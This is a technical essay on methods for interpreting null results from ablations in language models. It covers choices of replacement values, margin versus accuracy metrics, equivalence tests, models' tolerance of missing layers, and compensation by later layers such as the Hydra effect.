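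Li and Janson ablated individual attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the task of filling in a name. For the median component, the loss from replacing its output with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss from using zeros, 33.0% of the loss from using the mean, and 17.7% of the loss from using a value from a random prompt. Most of the loss measured with the usual replacements therefore came from the replacement values rather than from removing the component.

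The main options compare as follows.

| Replacement | What it can leave in place | Risk of unrelated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the ablated output | High, because later layers may receive unfamiliar inputs |
| Mean over a dataset | Whatever the dataset's prompts have in common | Usually lower than with zero |
| Output from another prompt | Whatever the two prompts have in common | Depends on the prompt; may insert a competing answer |
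| Optimised constant | Whatever helps across the dataset as a whole | Lowest on average, by construction |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* criticises zeroing because zero has no special meaning for a component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reached a similar view after trying both zeros and mean values to cut models down to the parts needed for a task. Zeroing required keeping more components to maintain performance.

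The harshness of zero ablation is an advantage, though, when the result is null. If zeroing a band of layers barely changes the model's predictions on average, replacing the band with the optimal constant must change them no more than that. Gentler methods are more likely to produce a false null because they can leave useful information in place.

Suppose that three-quarters of the prompts in a dataset have the answer "Paris" and the rest have the answer "London", and that the band adds 2 to the logit of the right answer relative to the other. The band's mean output then favours Paris by 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. On a Paris prompt, replacing the band's output with this mean lowers the relative logit of "Paris" by only 1, although the band contributed 2. The replacement counts as a total ablation because it doesn't depend on the individual prompt, but it still supplies half of the band's contribution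 on Paris prompts. Balancing the answers in the dataset removes this problem.

Replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt lets the researcher choose what to remove. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends this in most situations, but warns that the swap can detect only components whose output differs between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the swap can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss those that represent "political leader" or "the answer is a country". A null result from this pair would give no information about how the model processes the relation. To test that, the researcher would need to change the relation, for instance from "in the city of" to "in the country of".

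Adding noise, as Meng and colleagues did to the subject tokens, is a partial ablation because the noisy vector still depends on the original. In Li and Janson's GPT-2 XL experiment, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while replacing the vector with their constant lowered it to 8.7%. Slightly weaker noise can let the model recover the answer, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

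Noise can also disrupt parts of the model that the researcher did not mean to test. Zhang and Nanda studied heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When they added noise to a different word, these heads' attention to the right name fell from 58% to 26%, close to the 21% on the wrong name. In factual recall, noise produced a peak in the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL that was two to five times as high as the peak from swapping in a related subject. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise results illusory, but they recommend swapping wherever suitable prompts exist. They also extend the concern about unfamiliar inputs to ablations in general.

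No single kind of replacement can test everything about a band of layers. In Zeng and colleagues' dictionary experiment, zeroing the linear attention outputs in layers 16 to 18 showed that the model could answer without them. Swapping in outputs from another prompt showed that later layers use these outputs when they are present.

### Two interventions that disagree

Choe and colleagues applied two interventions to the same kinds of components and got conflicting results. They used 100 correctly answered facts per model and focused on the last subject token.

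The first method, severing, begins like causal tracing. The researchers added noise to the subject and restored one hidden state. They then returned one attention or MLP module to its corrupted value and measured how much of the recovered probability disappeared. They severed the layers where the recovery was most concentrated.

| Model | Recovery lost, MLP severed | Recovery lost, attention severed |
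|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.6% | −0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |

By this measure, attention hardly matters in the two Qwen-based models. But restoring early attention outputs in those models had brought back much of the answer, so the researchers ran clean prompts with the attention outputs at the last subject token set to zero over five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early attention in the Qwen-based models caused what they describe as a substantial drop in this count.

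Choe and colleagues trust the knockout more. They argue that severing does not suppress attention enough, because information can take other paths through attention when one route is blocked. That may be right, but they are themselves inferring redundancy from a near-null result, and the two tests differ in other ways. Severing inserted corrupted values at the most concentrated layer and measured the probability of a particular answer. The knockout inserted zeros across five layers and measured how many related words the model favoured. Its larger loss could come from the wider band, from unrelated damage caused by zeroing early layers, or from the broader measure.

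Timing is another possibility. If the restored state already contains what an early attention layer wrote, corrupting that layer's output afterwards takes nothing away.

Results from other models also make it harder to attribute the difference to architecture. Knocking out early attention caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but the significant drop in LLaMA-3.1-8B came from knocking out early MLPs. The Qwen-based 7B DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. To find out why the methods disagree, a researcher could change one feature at a time, zeroing only the most concentrated layer, severing all five, and recording both outcome measures each time.

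### A procedure for checking the intervention

The researcher ablates a narrow band of layers at each depth in the model, then repeats the sweep with wider bands, testing the subject and the last token separately. For a 32-layer model, widths of 1, 4 and 8 would be a reasonable start. If ablating layers 20 to 27 causes a large loss and ablating layers 12 to 19 causes none, the null result at 12 to 19 probably reflects timing. If no narrow band matters but most wide ones do, retrieval may be spread across several layers, or ablating wide bands may damage the model generally. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so it helps to check before comparing results.

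**One check is whether the answer can still be decoded.** A decoder is a simple function that predicts the answer from the model's internal vectors. The researcher fits a decoder at each depth in intact runs, then applies these decoders to the last token's vector in the ablated run before the band, after it and at the final layer. Three patterns are informative when the model still answers correctly.

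| Before the band | After the band | Final layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Readable | The answer had arrived before the band |
| Not readable | Readable | Readable | Something left running in the band produced it |
| Not readable | Not readable | Readable | Later layers retrieved or rebuilt it |

If the researcher zeroes the entire output of every layer in the band, the last token's vector is identical before and after the band. The second pattern can then arise only from a faulty intervention or unreliable decoders. It is more likely after an attention-only ablation, because the MLPs can still compute the answer.

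Decoders may find information that the model does not use, or miss information stored in an unexpected form. Li and Janson instead use the model's own layers as a check. They replace the attention outputs at the last token with fitted constants in every layer after a chosen point, but keep the MLPs running. If the prediction barely changes, the last token already held the information it needed from the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the difference from the intact model's predictions became very small, below 0.01 on their loss measure, when the replacement started at around layer 35 of 48. A standard linear decoder did not reach that level even at the last layer.

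The same kind of check works at the subject. Geva and colleagues found a sharp fall in subject-related words after disabling early MLPs. This confirmed that the intervention had removed something relevant, whether or not the final answer changed.

In a positive control, the researcher applies the same ablation, with the same layers, tokens and type of replacement, to a task that other evidence shows to depend on those layers. For the linear attention in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen3.5-9B, the dictionary task would work if the researcher measures the margin, which roughly halved in the original experiment. If the control shows no loss, the null result on the main task is uninterpretable. For example, the code may have masked the wrong layers, or the replacement may have preserved too much of what it replaced.

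Sia and colleagues included a control of this kind in their translation study. In separate runs, they masked the examples and the sentence to be translated. In the Llama 3.1 models, masking the sentence still reduced translation quality at depths where masking the examples no longer did. The mask was therefore still blocking information the model needed, so a failed mask cannot explain the null result for the examples.

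## Checking that the measurement could have shown an effect

An ablation can remove the retrieval step without changing the reported score. The score may respond only to large losses, or the sample of prompts may be too small to detect the change. The model may also tolerate missing layers so well that almost any task would have given the same result.

### Accuracy, probability and margin

Accuracy changes only when another token overtakes the right answer, so it doesn't register smaller losses. Probability changes continuously, but softmax keeps it close to 1 when the right answer's logit leads by a large margin. In this invented example, each ablation reduces that margin by 3, and only two answers have non-negligible probability.

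| Margin before | Margin after | Probability before | Probability after | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.99995 | 0.9991 | Right |
| 7 | 4 | 0.9991 | 0.982 | Right |
| 4 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.731 | Right |
| 1 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.119 | Wrong |

Accuracy changes only in the last row. Probability falls by less than 0.001 in the first row and by 0.61 in the last, although the logit drops by the same amount in both.

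A strong model on an easy task starts near the top of this table or above it. In Zeng and colleagues' dictionary experiment, the average margin fell from 23.8 to 11.6. On a two-answer prompt, that fall would lower the probability of the right answer by only about 0.00001, so measuring probability instead of accuracy would not have revealed the loss.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports how much of the margin between the right and wrong answers its interventions remove, as a percentage. 0% means no change, and above 100% the wrong answer is ahead on average. The paper treats a decrease of about 50% as a significant effect even when the intervention flips about 0% of the model's predictions. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a similar mathematical example. Removing any one component moves a decision's score by a half,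 but the decision flips only when the score moves by 1, so every component looks dispensable to someone who records only decisions.

The margin can also miss an effect, because it compares the right answer with only one wrong answer. If the researcher tracks "Seattle" against "Paris" and the ablation makes the model answer "Portland", the margin may not change. It is safer to record accuracy as well, or to measure the margin against the highest-scoring wrong answer.

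KL divergence avoids the choice of a wrong answer by comparing the model's whole output distribution before and after the ablation:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

Here P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities of token t in the intact and ablated runs, and the sum is over the vocabulary. This measure detects damage of any kind, including damage unrelated to retrieval. But because it is calculated from probabilities, it also shrinks when the model is very confident. In the first row of the table, it would be only about 0.0007 nats.

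Zhang and Nanda compared all three measures and recommend the margin, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Earlier research had identified two such heads in GPT-2 small. When Zhang and Nanda restored heads' outputs in runs with swapped names, the margin and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability detected only one, probably because the right answer's probability was already low in those runs and had little room to fall further. In an ablation of an intact model, the probability usually starts near 1 and has little room to rise.

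The result can also depend on how the researcher collects the answers. Song and colleagues removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Only the first few layers seemed to matter when they compared the likelihoods the model gave to the listed options, but removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial losses when they let the model write out its answer.

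The paper reports near-perfect key-value retrieval accuracy after removing any one of the later layers, but this result came from likelihood scoring. The paper's comparison on MMLU is a reason to repeat the retrieval test with written answers before concluding that those layers contribute little. The researchers also suspected that LLaMA-3.1-8B was strong enough to hide an effect, so they ran the task on the older LLaMA-1 7B, where accuracy dropped noticeably when they removed layer 8 or layer 10. Using a weaker model is one way to avoid a ceiling effect, but it changes the model under study. Adding more pairs to the list or making the keys more alike would make the task harder without changing the model.

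### Twenty-one heads in a vision-language model

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that read both images and text, illustrates how much a count of right answers can miss. The study showed models a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. To answer "red", the model has to use a stored fact and disregard the colour in the picture.

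In Qwen-VL 7B, which has 28 layers, researchers found 21 attention heads that promote the remembered colour, all between layers 17 and 26. They then set the heads' outputs at the last token to zero, first one head at a time and then all 21 together. The test used 212 images for which the intact model had correctly reported both the usual colour and the visible one.

Removing all 21 heads changed the answer from the usual colour to the visible one in 68.4% of cases, or about 145 images. Removing the most influential single head did so in 9.4%, or about 20 images. For 85.5% of the images that flipped when the whole group was removed, or about 124 of the 145, no single head's removal changed the answer. A researcher who removed heads individually and counted only flips would therefore have found no head that mattered for those images. But removing a single head still reduced the margin by 0.2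 to 1.7. The paper does not tie this range to a particular model.

Accuracy misses more of the effect in some models than in others. In PaliGemma 3B, one head flipped 58.7% of the answers by itself, and of the images whose answers the group flipped, only 35.3% had answers that no single head could flip.

Lietzow and colleagues discuss these results under the heading of redundancy, but they also describe the heads as making partial contributions that are individually insufficient. That description fits an additive mechanism better than one with several routes that are each sufficient. The flips alone are consistent with both mechanisms. The losses in margin favour the additive one, though a head with an incomplete backup would also produce a partial loss.

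### Effects that cancel

An average change near zero can mean that the ablation does little on any prompt, or that it helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Suppose a band contains subject heads that respond to "Colosseum" and raise "Rome" more than "Italy". On a prompt asking for the city, removing the band lowers the margin of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.5. On a prompt asking for the country, "Italy" is the right answer, so removing the band raises that margin by 1.5. If half of the prompts ask for each, the average change is zero even though the band affects every prompt.

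An ablation can change many answers without changing accuracy. If it makes 20 correct answers wrong and corrects 20 wrong ones, the score stays the same. Counting the two kinds of change separately would reveal both. Many studies instead test only prompts that the intact model answers correctly, which rules out corrections but limits the result to those prompts.

Contributions can also cancel within a single prompt. Besides the 21 promoting heads in Qwen-VL 7B, Lietzow and colleagues found eight that worked in the opposite direction. One of them, head 7 of layer 18, shares its layer with two promoting heads. Disabling the whole layer removes all three, so the measured change is only their net effect. A band whose heads push strongly in both directions could give a null result that disappears when the researcher removes only some of the heads.

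Plotting the change in margin for each prompt and splitting the results by relation or answer makes cancellation across prompts easy to see. It doesn't reveal cancellation within a prompt, which requires smaller ablations to detect.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Researchers often support a null result with a significance test. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect were zero. A p-value above 0.05 means that such a result would not be surprising if the true effect were zero, but it may be just as unsurprising if the effect were large, especially in a small sample.

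Altman and Bland (1995) warn about this in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, using a trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled only 100, which gave it a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the investigators considered worthwhile. The investigators found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Yet the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

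Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five were statistically significant, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Ablation papers that each report "no significant effect" from a few dozen prompts could likewise be missing a consistent drop in performance.

In the vision-language study, for example, Lietzow and colleagues repeated their experiment on a second set of images, but only 21 of them suited the model LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Removing the heads flipped eight of the 21 answers that depended on stored knowledge (38.1%) and three of the 21 that depended on the picture (14.3%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.227), but it was large and in the same direction as in the other four models, so it is not evidence that the heads affected both kinds of answer equally.

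### Testing whether an effect is negligible

A finite experiment can show that an effect is smaller than an amount the researcher chose in advance, but not that the effect is exactly zero. The chosen amount, called the equivalence bound, is the largest effect the researcher is willing to call negligible.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, called two one-sided tests. Pharmacologists already used such tests to check whether a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The first test assumes that the ablation lowers the average margin by at least the bound, and the second assumes that it raises the margin by at least the bound. If the data are surprising under both assumptions, the researcher rejects both and concludes that the average effect lies inside the bound. With n prompts, a mean change m, a standard deviation of the changes s and a bound Δ, the two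 test statistics are:

t₁ = (m + Δ) / (s/√n)

t₂ = (m − Δ) / (s/√n)

At the 5% level with a large sample, t₁ must be above about 1.65 and t₂ below about −1.65. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the mean change must lie entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

In an invented example, an intact model has an average margin of 3.0 on a set of retrieval prompts. Before disabling layers 12 to 19, the researcher sets a bound of 0.15, or 5% of the margin. The mean change is −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The next table shows what follows if these figures came from 400 prompts and if they came from 40.

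| | 400 prompts | 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean | 0.045 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary p-value for "no effect" | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 90% interval for the mean change | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.26 to 0.22 |
| Larger p-value of the two one-sided tests | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Conclusion | Average effect within the bound | Undecided |

A researcher who ran only the ordinary significance test would report "no significant effect" in both columns, and the smaller study would even have the higher p-value. But the interval from 400 prompts excludes an average loss of 0.15, while the interval from 40 prompts still allows a loss of 0.26, so the smaller study is inconclusive.

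The two kinds of test can also disagree when an effect is real but very small. If the researcher used 4,000 prompts and found a mean change of −0.05, the 95% interval would run from about −0.08 to −0.02. The effect would be significantly different from zero but well inside the bound, so the band would contribute to the average margin by an amount the researcher considers negligible.

Lakens also gives a formula for planning the sample size. For paired measurements with a true effect of zero, an 80% chance of a conclusive result requires about 8.6 × (s/Δ)² prompts. Here s/Δ is 6, so the researcher needs about 310 prompts for an 80% chance and about 390 for a 90% chance, which makes 400 a sensible choice. Halving the bound Δ would quadruple the required number of prompts.

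A bound on the drop in margin is useful only if it is smaller than the drop predicted by the hypothesis the researcher wants to exclude. If all 32 layers contributed equally to a margin of 3.0, a band of eight would supply 0.75, a band of four 0.375 and a single layer 0.09. A bound of 0.15 can therefore exclude an equal share for either band, but not for a single layer. It also cannot exclude a distributed mechanism in which the ablated band contributes very little.

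For fields where theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests setting the bound at the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. That would be a poor choice here because, with 40 prompts, the bound would be about 0.42, more than the equal share of four layers. Researchers can usually generate more prompts easily, so they can choose the bound first and then a sample size to suit it.

The test concerns the average effect, which can be negligible even when the effect on each prompt is large. Zeroing a band is deterministic, so rerunning a prompt gives the same change, apart from small rounding differences. The standard deviation of 0.9 in the example therefore reflects real differences between prompts. If half of the 400 prompts lost 0.92 and the other half gained 0.88, the mean and standard deviation would match the example exactly, but the effect on every prompt would be about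 six times the bound.

The formulas also assume that the prompts are independent. If the researcher makes 400 prompts by writing 20 facts in 20 ways each, the results for one fact may be so alike that the sample gives little more information than 20 independent prompts. The researcher can avoid overstating the precision by averaging the results for each fact and then testing the 20 averages.

### Models that tolerate missing layers

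Even a precise null result can show little about retrieval in particular. If a model performs every task about as well without layers 12 to 19, its success at retrieval may only reflect a general tolerance for losing those layers.

When Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped layers one at a time, the models kept 72 to 95% of their top-ranked predictions. The middle layers were also the least sensitive on tests of commonsense and simple science questions. But these single-layer results do not show how much damage to expect from removing eight layers together. At 72%, more than a quarter of the predictions changed, which is not a null result. Later layers may account for part of the tolerance by compensating for the missing layer.

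Earlier work by Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed far more. They cut blocks of adjacent layers out of several models, then briefly retrained most of the models to repair the mismatch where layers had been removed. Llama-2-70B lost up to about half of its layers before its MMLU score collapsed to chance. Other models reached that point sooner, Mistral-7B at about 35% and the Qwen models at about 20%. Retraining improved MMLU scores only modestly, so it does not explain most of the tolerance to layer removal.

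This result should not be read as one about middle layers, for two reasons. The removed blocks came mostly from the deeper part of the models. The researchers also selected each block because the residual stream pointed in similar directions entering and leaving it, so they were choosing the blocks whose removal was most likely to be harmless. Removing a band of layers fixed in advance could do more damage.

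Other measures showed losses that MMLU did not. In the retrained models, the error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily as more layers were removed, without the sudden collapse seen in MMLU. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers are important for storing knowledge and the deeper ones for reasoning. That may be right, but we would also expect MMLU scores to stay flat and then collapse if removing each layer slightly reduced the margin. Measuring the margins on the MMLU questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

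The order of tasks by sensitivity to layer removal also varies between models. Song and colleagues found that removing a single middle or late layer from LLaMA-3.1-8B hardly affected HellaSwag, while GSM8K depended strongly on those layers. In Qwen3-8B, removing a single layer, such as 6, 23 or 35, could cut GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

A small hybrid model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, shows the clearest contrast between tasks under one ablation. Each of its 36 blocks runs attention alongside Mamba-2, which carries information forward in a fixed-size state. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, zeroed the attention outputs in the middle third of the blocks and left everything else running. The last column below shows the score minus the score expected from guessing, which is about 0.25 for the three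 multiple-choice tests and zero for GSM8K.

| Task | Intact | Middle-third attention removed | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.400 | 0.000 | 100% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.568 | 0.441 | 40% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.512 | 0.412 | 38% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.736 | 0.555 | 37% |

MMLU fell far less than GSM8K, though by more than the raw scores suggest. The GSM8K result comes from only 50 problems, but the model would be very unlikely to fail all 50 if its true success rate were still above about 6%.

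Borobia and colleagues conclude that attention in the middle layers is especially important for chains of mathematical reasoning. The task format may also contribute, because a GSM8K answer takes many correct tokens in a row and a small loss at each step can ruin it, while an MMLU answer needs only one choice. Gromov and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. The score stayed flat as they removed layers, so a longer answer alone did not make the task fragile in that model.

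If the score on a retrieval task had held up under the same ablation of Falcon-H1, the null result would have been informative. The GSM8K score collapsed, which shows that the ablation removed something the model relies on, so a general tolerance of ablation could not have explained the retrieval result. If all four scores had held up, general tolerance would have been the simplest explanation.

The same study has the opposite problem with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions. The intact Falcon-H1 scored 0.223, and none of the eight ablations lowered that score. Removing all attention reduced the MMLU score to 0.228, which is below chance, but left TruthfulQA at 0.227. The TruthfulQA score may have had no room to fall, in which case it can't provide evidence about any component. This is a simpler reading than that of Borobia and colleagues,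 who describe factual discrimination as the ability most robust to ablation.

### Control bands and control tasks

When a retrieval task survives the ablation of a band of layers, such as layers 12 to 19, researchers should compare the result with the effect of ablating equally wide bands elsewhere in the model, and with the effect of the same ablation on other tasks.

| Other tasks without layers 12 to 19 | Retrieval without other bands of eight layers | What the researcher can conclude |
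|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | Fails for at least one | The ablation matters and the retrieval test can detect a loss, so the null result is specific to this band and task |
| All survive | Survives for every middle band | The model tolerates missing middle layers in general |
| At least one fails | Survives for every band | Either no single band is necessary for retrieval, or the retrieval score cannot easily fall |

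Even in the first row, the model may still use the band for retrieval and have another route. In the third row, the next step is to go back to the margin or use harder prompts.

A good control task resembles the retrieval task in everything except retrieval. Lietzow and colleagues used the same recoloured images for both questions and changed only the wording, from what colour a strawberry usually is to what colour this one is. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing the 21 heads flipped 68.4% of answers to the first question and 2.4% to the second. The model could still process the image and the question and name a colour, so general damage does not explain the loss.

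The two tasks should also start with similar margins. If the margin is 10 for retrieval and 2 for the control task, an ablation that lowers both by 3 will make the model fail the control task without changing its retrieval accuracy. The ablation would seem to spare retrieval specifically, even though it reduced both margins equally. If the starting margins differ, it is safer to compare the losses in margin than the accuracies.

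A comparison with control bands must also be able to show a difference. Borobia and colleagues removed all six full-attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer hybrid, and compared the damage with that from removing six random layers. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was 0.210 without the attention layers and 0.206 without the random ones. Scores that low leave little room for a difference, so the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 7.6 in the intact model to 625 without the attention layers and to an average of 41,154 without random ones. By this measure, the attention layers look much less important than others.

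That average depends on a single draw. One of the five random sets included the model's first layer and had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, below the 625 for the attention layers, so leaving out that draw reverses the comparison. Borobia and colleagues note the high variance and advise caution. A control band should therefore exclude the first layer, and the results for each band are more useful than their average.

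A researcher also cannot show that two tasks differ by noting that one loss is significant and the other is not. Suppose the margin falls by 0.10 on retrieval and by 0.14 on the control task, each with a standard error of 0.06. Only the second loss is significant at the 5% level, but the difference between them is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.08 if the two sets of prompts are independent. The researcher therefore has no evidence that the band matters more for one task than for the other, and would need to test the difference itself to claim that retrieval is unusually tolerant.

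A 32-layer model has 25 possible bands of eight adjacent layers, or 23 without those that include the first or last layer. Testing all 23 shows how the effect of ablating layers 12 to 19 ranks among them. If it falls near the middle of the ranking, the null result is weak evidence of anything specific to those layers. But neighbouring bands share up to seven layers, so 23 similar results count as far fewer than 23 independent ones.

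## Testing whether later layers compensated

A band of layers can do much of the retrieval even when ablating it gives a precise null result specific to that band, because later layers may offset its loss. To detect this, the researcher measures the band's own contribution to the margin separately from the later layers' response.

### Direct, total and compensatory effects

At the last token, the margin is a sum of contributions from every part of the model:

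margin = (w·x₀ + Σ w·oₖ) / S

Here x₀ is the starting vector, oₖ is the output of the k-th attention or MLP layer, and w is the direction that raises the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. S is the scaling factor of the final normalisation, which grows with the length of the final vector. Each term w·oₖ/S is one layer's direct contribution.

McGrath and colleagues use a decomposition like this to separate three effects of an ablation. If Y is the output of interest, such as the margin, they are:

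total effect = Y(band ablated, later layers free) − Y(intact)

direct effect = Y(band ablated, later layers held at their intact outputs) − Y(intact)

compensatory effect = Σ over later layers (contribution after ablation − contribution before)

If S stays the same, the total effect is the sum of the direct and compensatory effects. A band can therefore have a large direct effect and almost no total effect. The next table shows two invented models in which this happens.

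| | Layers 1–11 | Layers 12–19 | Layers 20–32 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, intact | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Model A, band ablated | 3.0 | 0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Model B, intact | 5.7 | 3.0 | −2.7 | 6.0 |
| Model B, band ablated | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |

In both models, ablating the band has a direct effect of −3.0, a compensatory effect of +2.7 and a total effect of −0.3. In model A, the later layers start to support the answer when the band is removed, so they act as a backup. In model B, the later layers only stop cancelling the band's output. The band's net contribution was therefore small even before the ablation, and layers 1 to 11 supplied nearly the whole margin.

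McGrath and colleagues describe both patterns with one equation, y = x + f, where x is the component's output and f is the later response. If f always equals −x, which they call erasure, y is zero whatever happens to x. If f is zero while x is intact and equals the missing value when x is removed, y also stays the same. Removing x has no total effect in either case, so we cannot tell the two patterns apart from the total effect alone.

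### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured these effects in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top-ranked token with the change in that logit after the ablation.

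Removing a layer takes away its contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use its output, so the researchers expected the total loss to be at least as large as the direct one. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. They traced the difference to two kinds of response:

- **A later attention layer contributed more.** In their examples, such as one in which they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when it lost one.
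- **Late MLPs suppressed less.** In the intact model, these layers lower the logit of the top-ranked token. They lowered it by less when an attention layer promoting that token was missing.

For each ablated layer, the researchers also fitted a straight line to the compensatory effect against the direct effect across prompts. The fit was closest at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensatory effect. The slope, which measures how complete the compensation was, was below one at every layer past layer 13, so some loss remained on average. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

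Most of the response to ablating early layers came from changes in attention, but almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 came from the late MLPs. The study's most predictable compensation therefore resembles model B more than model A.

If later layers compensate for about 70% of the ablation's effect, that can easily explain a null result on accuracy. It is a less convincing explanation when the margin has not changed either, because the remaining effect should still reduce the margin.

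The 70% figure may not apply when a band of layers is ablated together. McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time, and ablating layers 18 to 20 together would remove the compensating attention layer along with the layer it compensates for. They also measured the logit of the top-ranked token rather than the margin between the right and wrong answers. If late MLPs suppress both answers equally, weaker suppression would restore the logit without changing the margin.

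Earlier researchers suspected that such repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was a useful test because its developers trained it without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would favour models that tolerate the loss, but they call this a conjecture.

### Repair of single attention heads

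Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour at a finer scale by ablating single attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

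Because a typical head matters on few tokens, repair was averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes almost nothing offset the loss, and sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved without it. An average repair rate is therefore a poor predictor of repair on any particular prompt.

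Part of the repair came from individual neurons in the final MLP layer that normally counteract the head's output. For one head in Llama-7B, a single one of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. Averaging each neuron's response over many prompts could therefore miss this compensation.

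Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that induction heads do not seem to show repair. These heads continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that followed the same text earlier in the prompt. If this holds up, compensation may explain null results less well on some in-context retrieval tasks than on tasks that require recalling stored facts.

#### Repair by the final normalisation

A third source of repair does not involve any later attention or MLP layer. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by S. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the result as a zero-sum dynamic, in which each component's share grows when another's shrinks. If no later layer changes its output, Rushing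 and Nanda show that:

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The total effect is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the direct loss.

They tested this in Pythia-160M, where each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation follows a head in the last layer. For one such head, S/S′ was above 1 on about 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with one from other text, 99% when it was replaced with the mean, and 100% when it was set to zero. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been contributing positively to it.

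For each token, they divided the repair due to rescaling by the head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. The average was around 30% across many layers. They advise treating this figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise estimate, because the ratio takes extreme values when the direct effect is small. In their introduction, they describe the 30% as a share of the repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect.

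Rescaling by the final normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can make the right answer's remaining lead look larger but cannot change which answer ranks first. It also does not explain all repair. Gong and colleagues ablated the main heads for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small and scored later heads by how much their importance grew. The score ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time. This rose to 98% when they held the scaling factors of all the model's normalisations at their values from the intact model, so rescaling had slightly obscured the backups rather than created them.

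### Repair as an opposing response that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair is usually opposition that existed before the ablation. In their account, later components counteract an earlier signal in proportion to its strength. When an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too, so a later component seems to be compensating for the damage.

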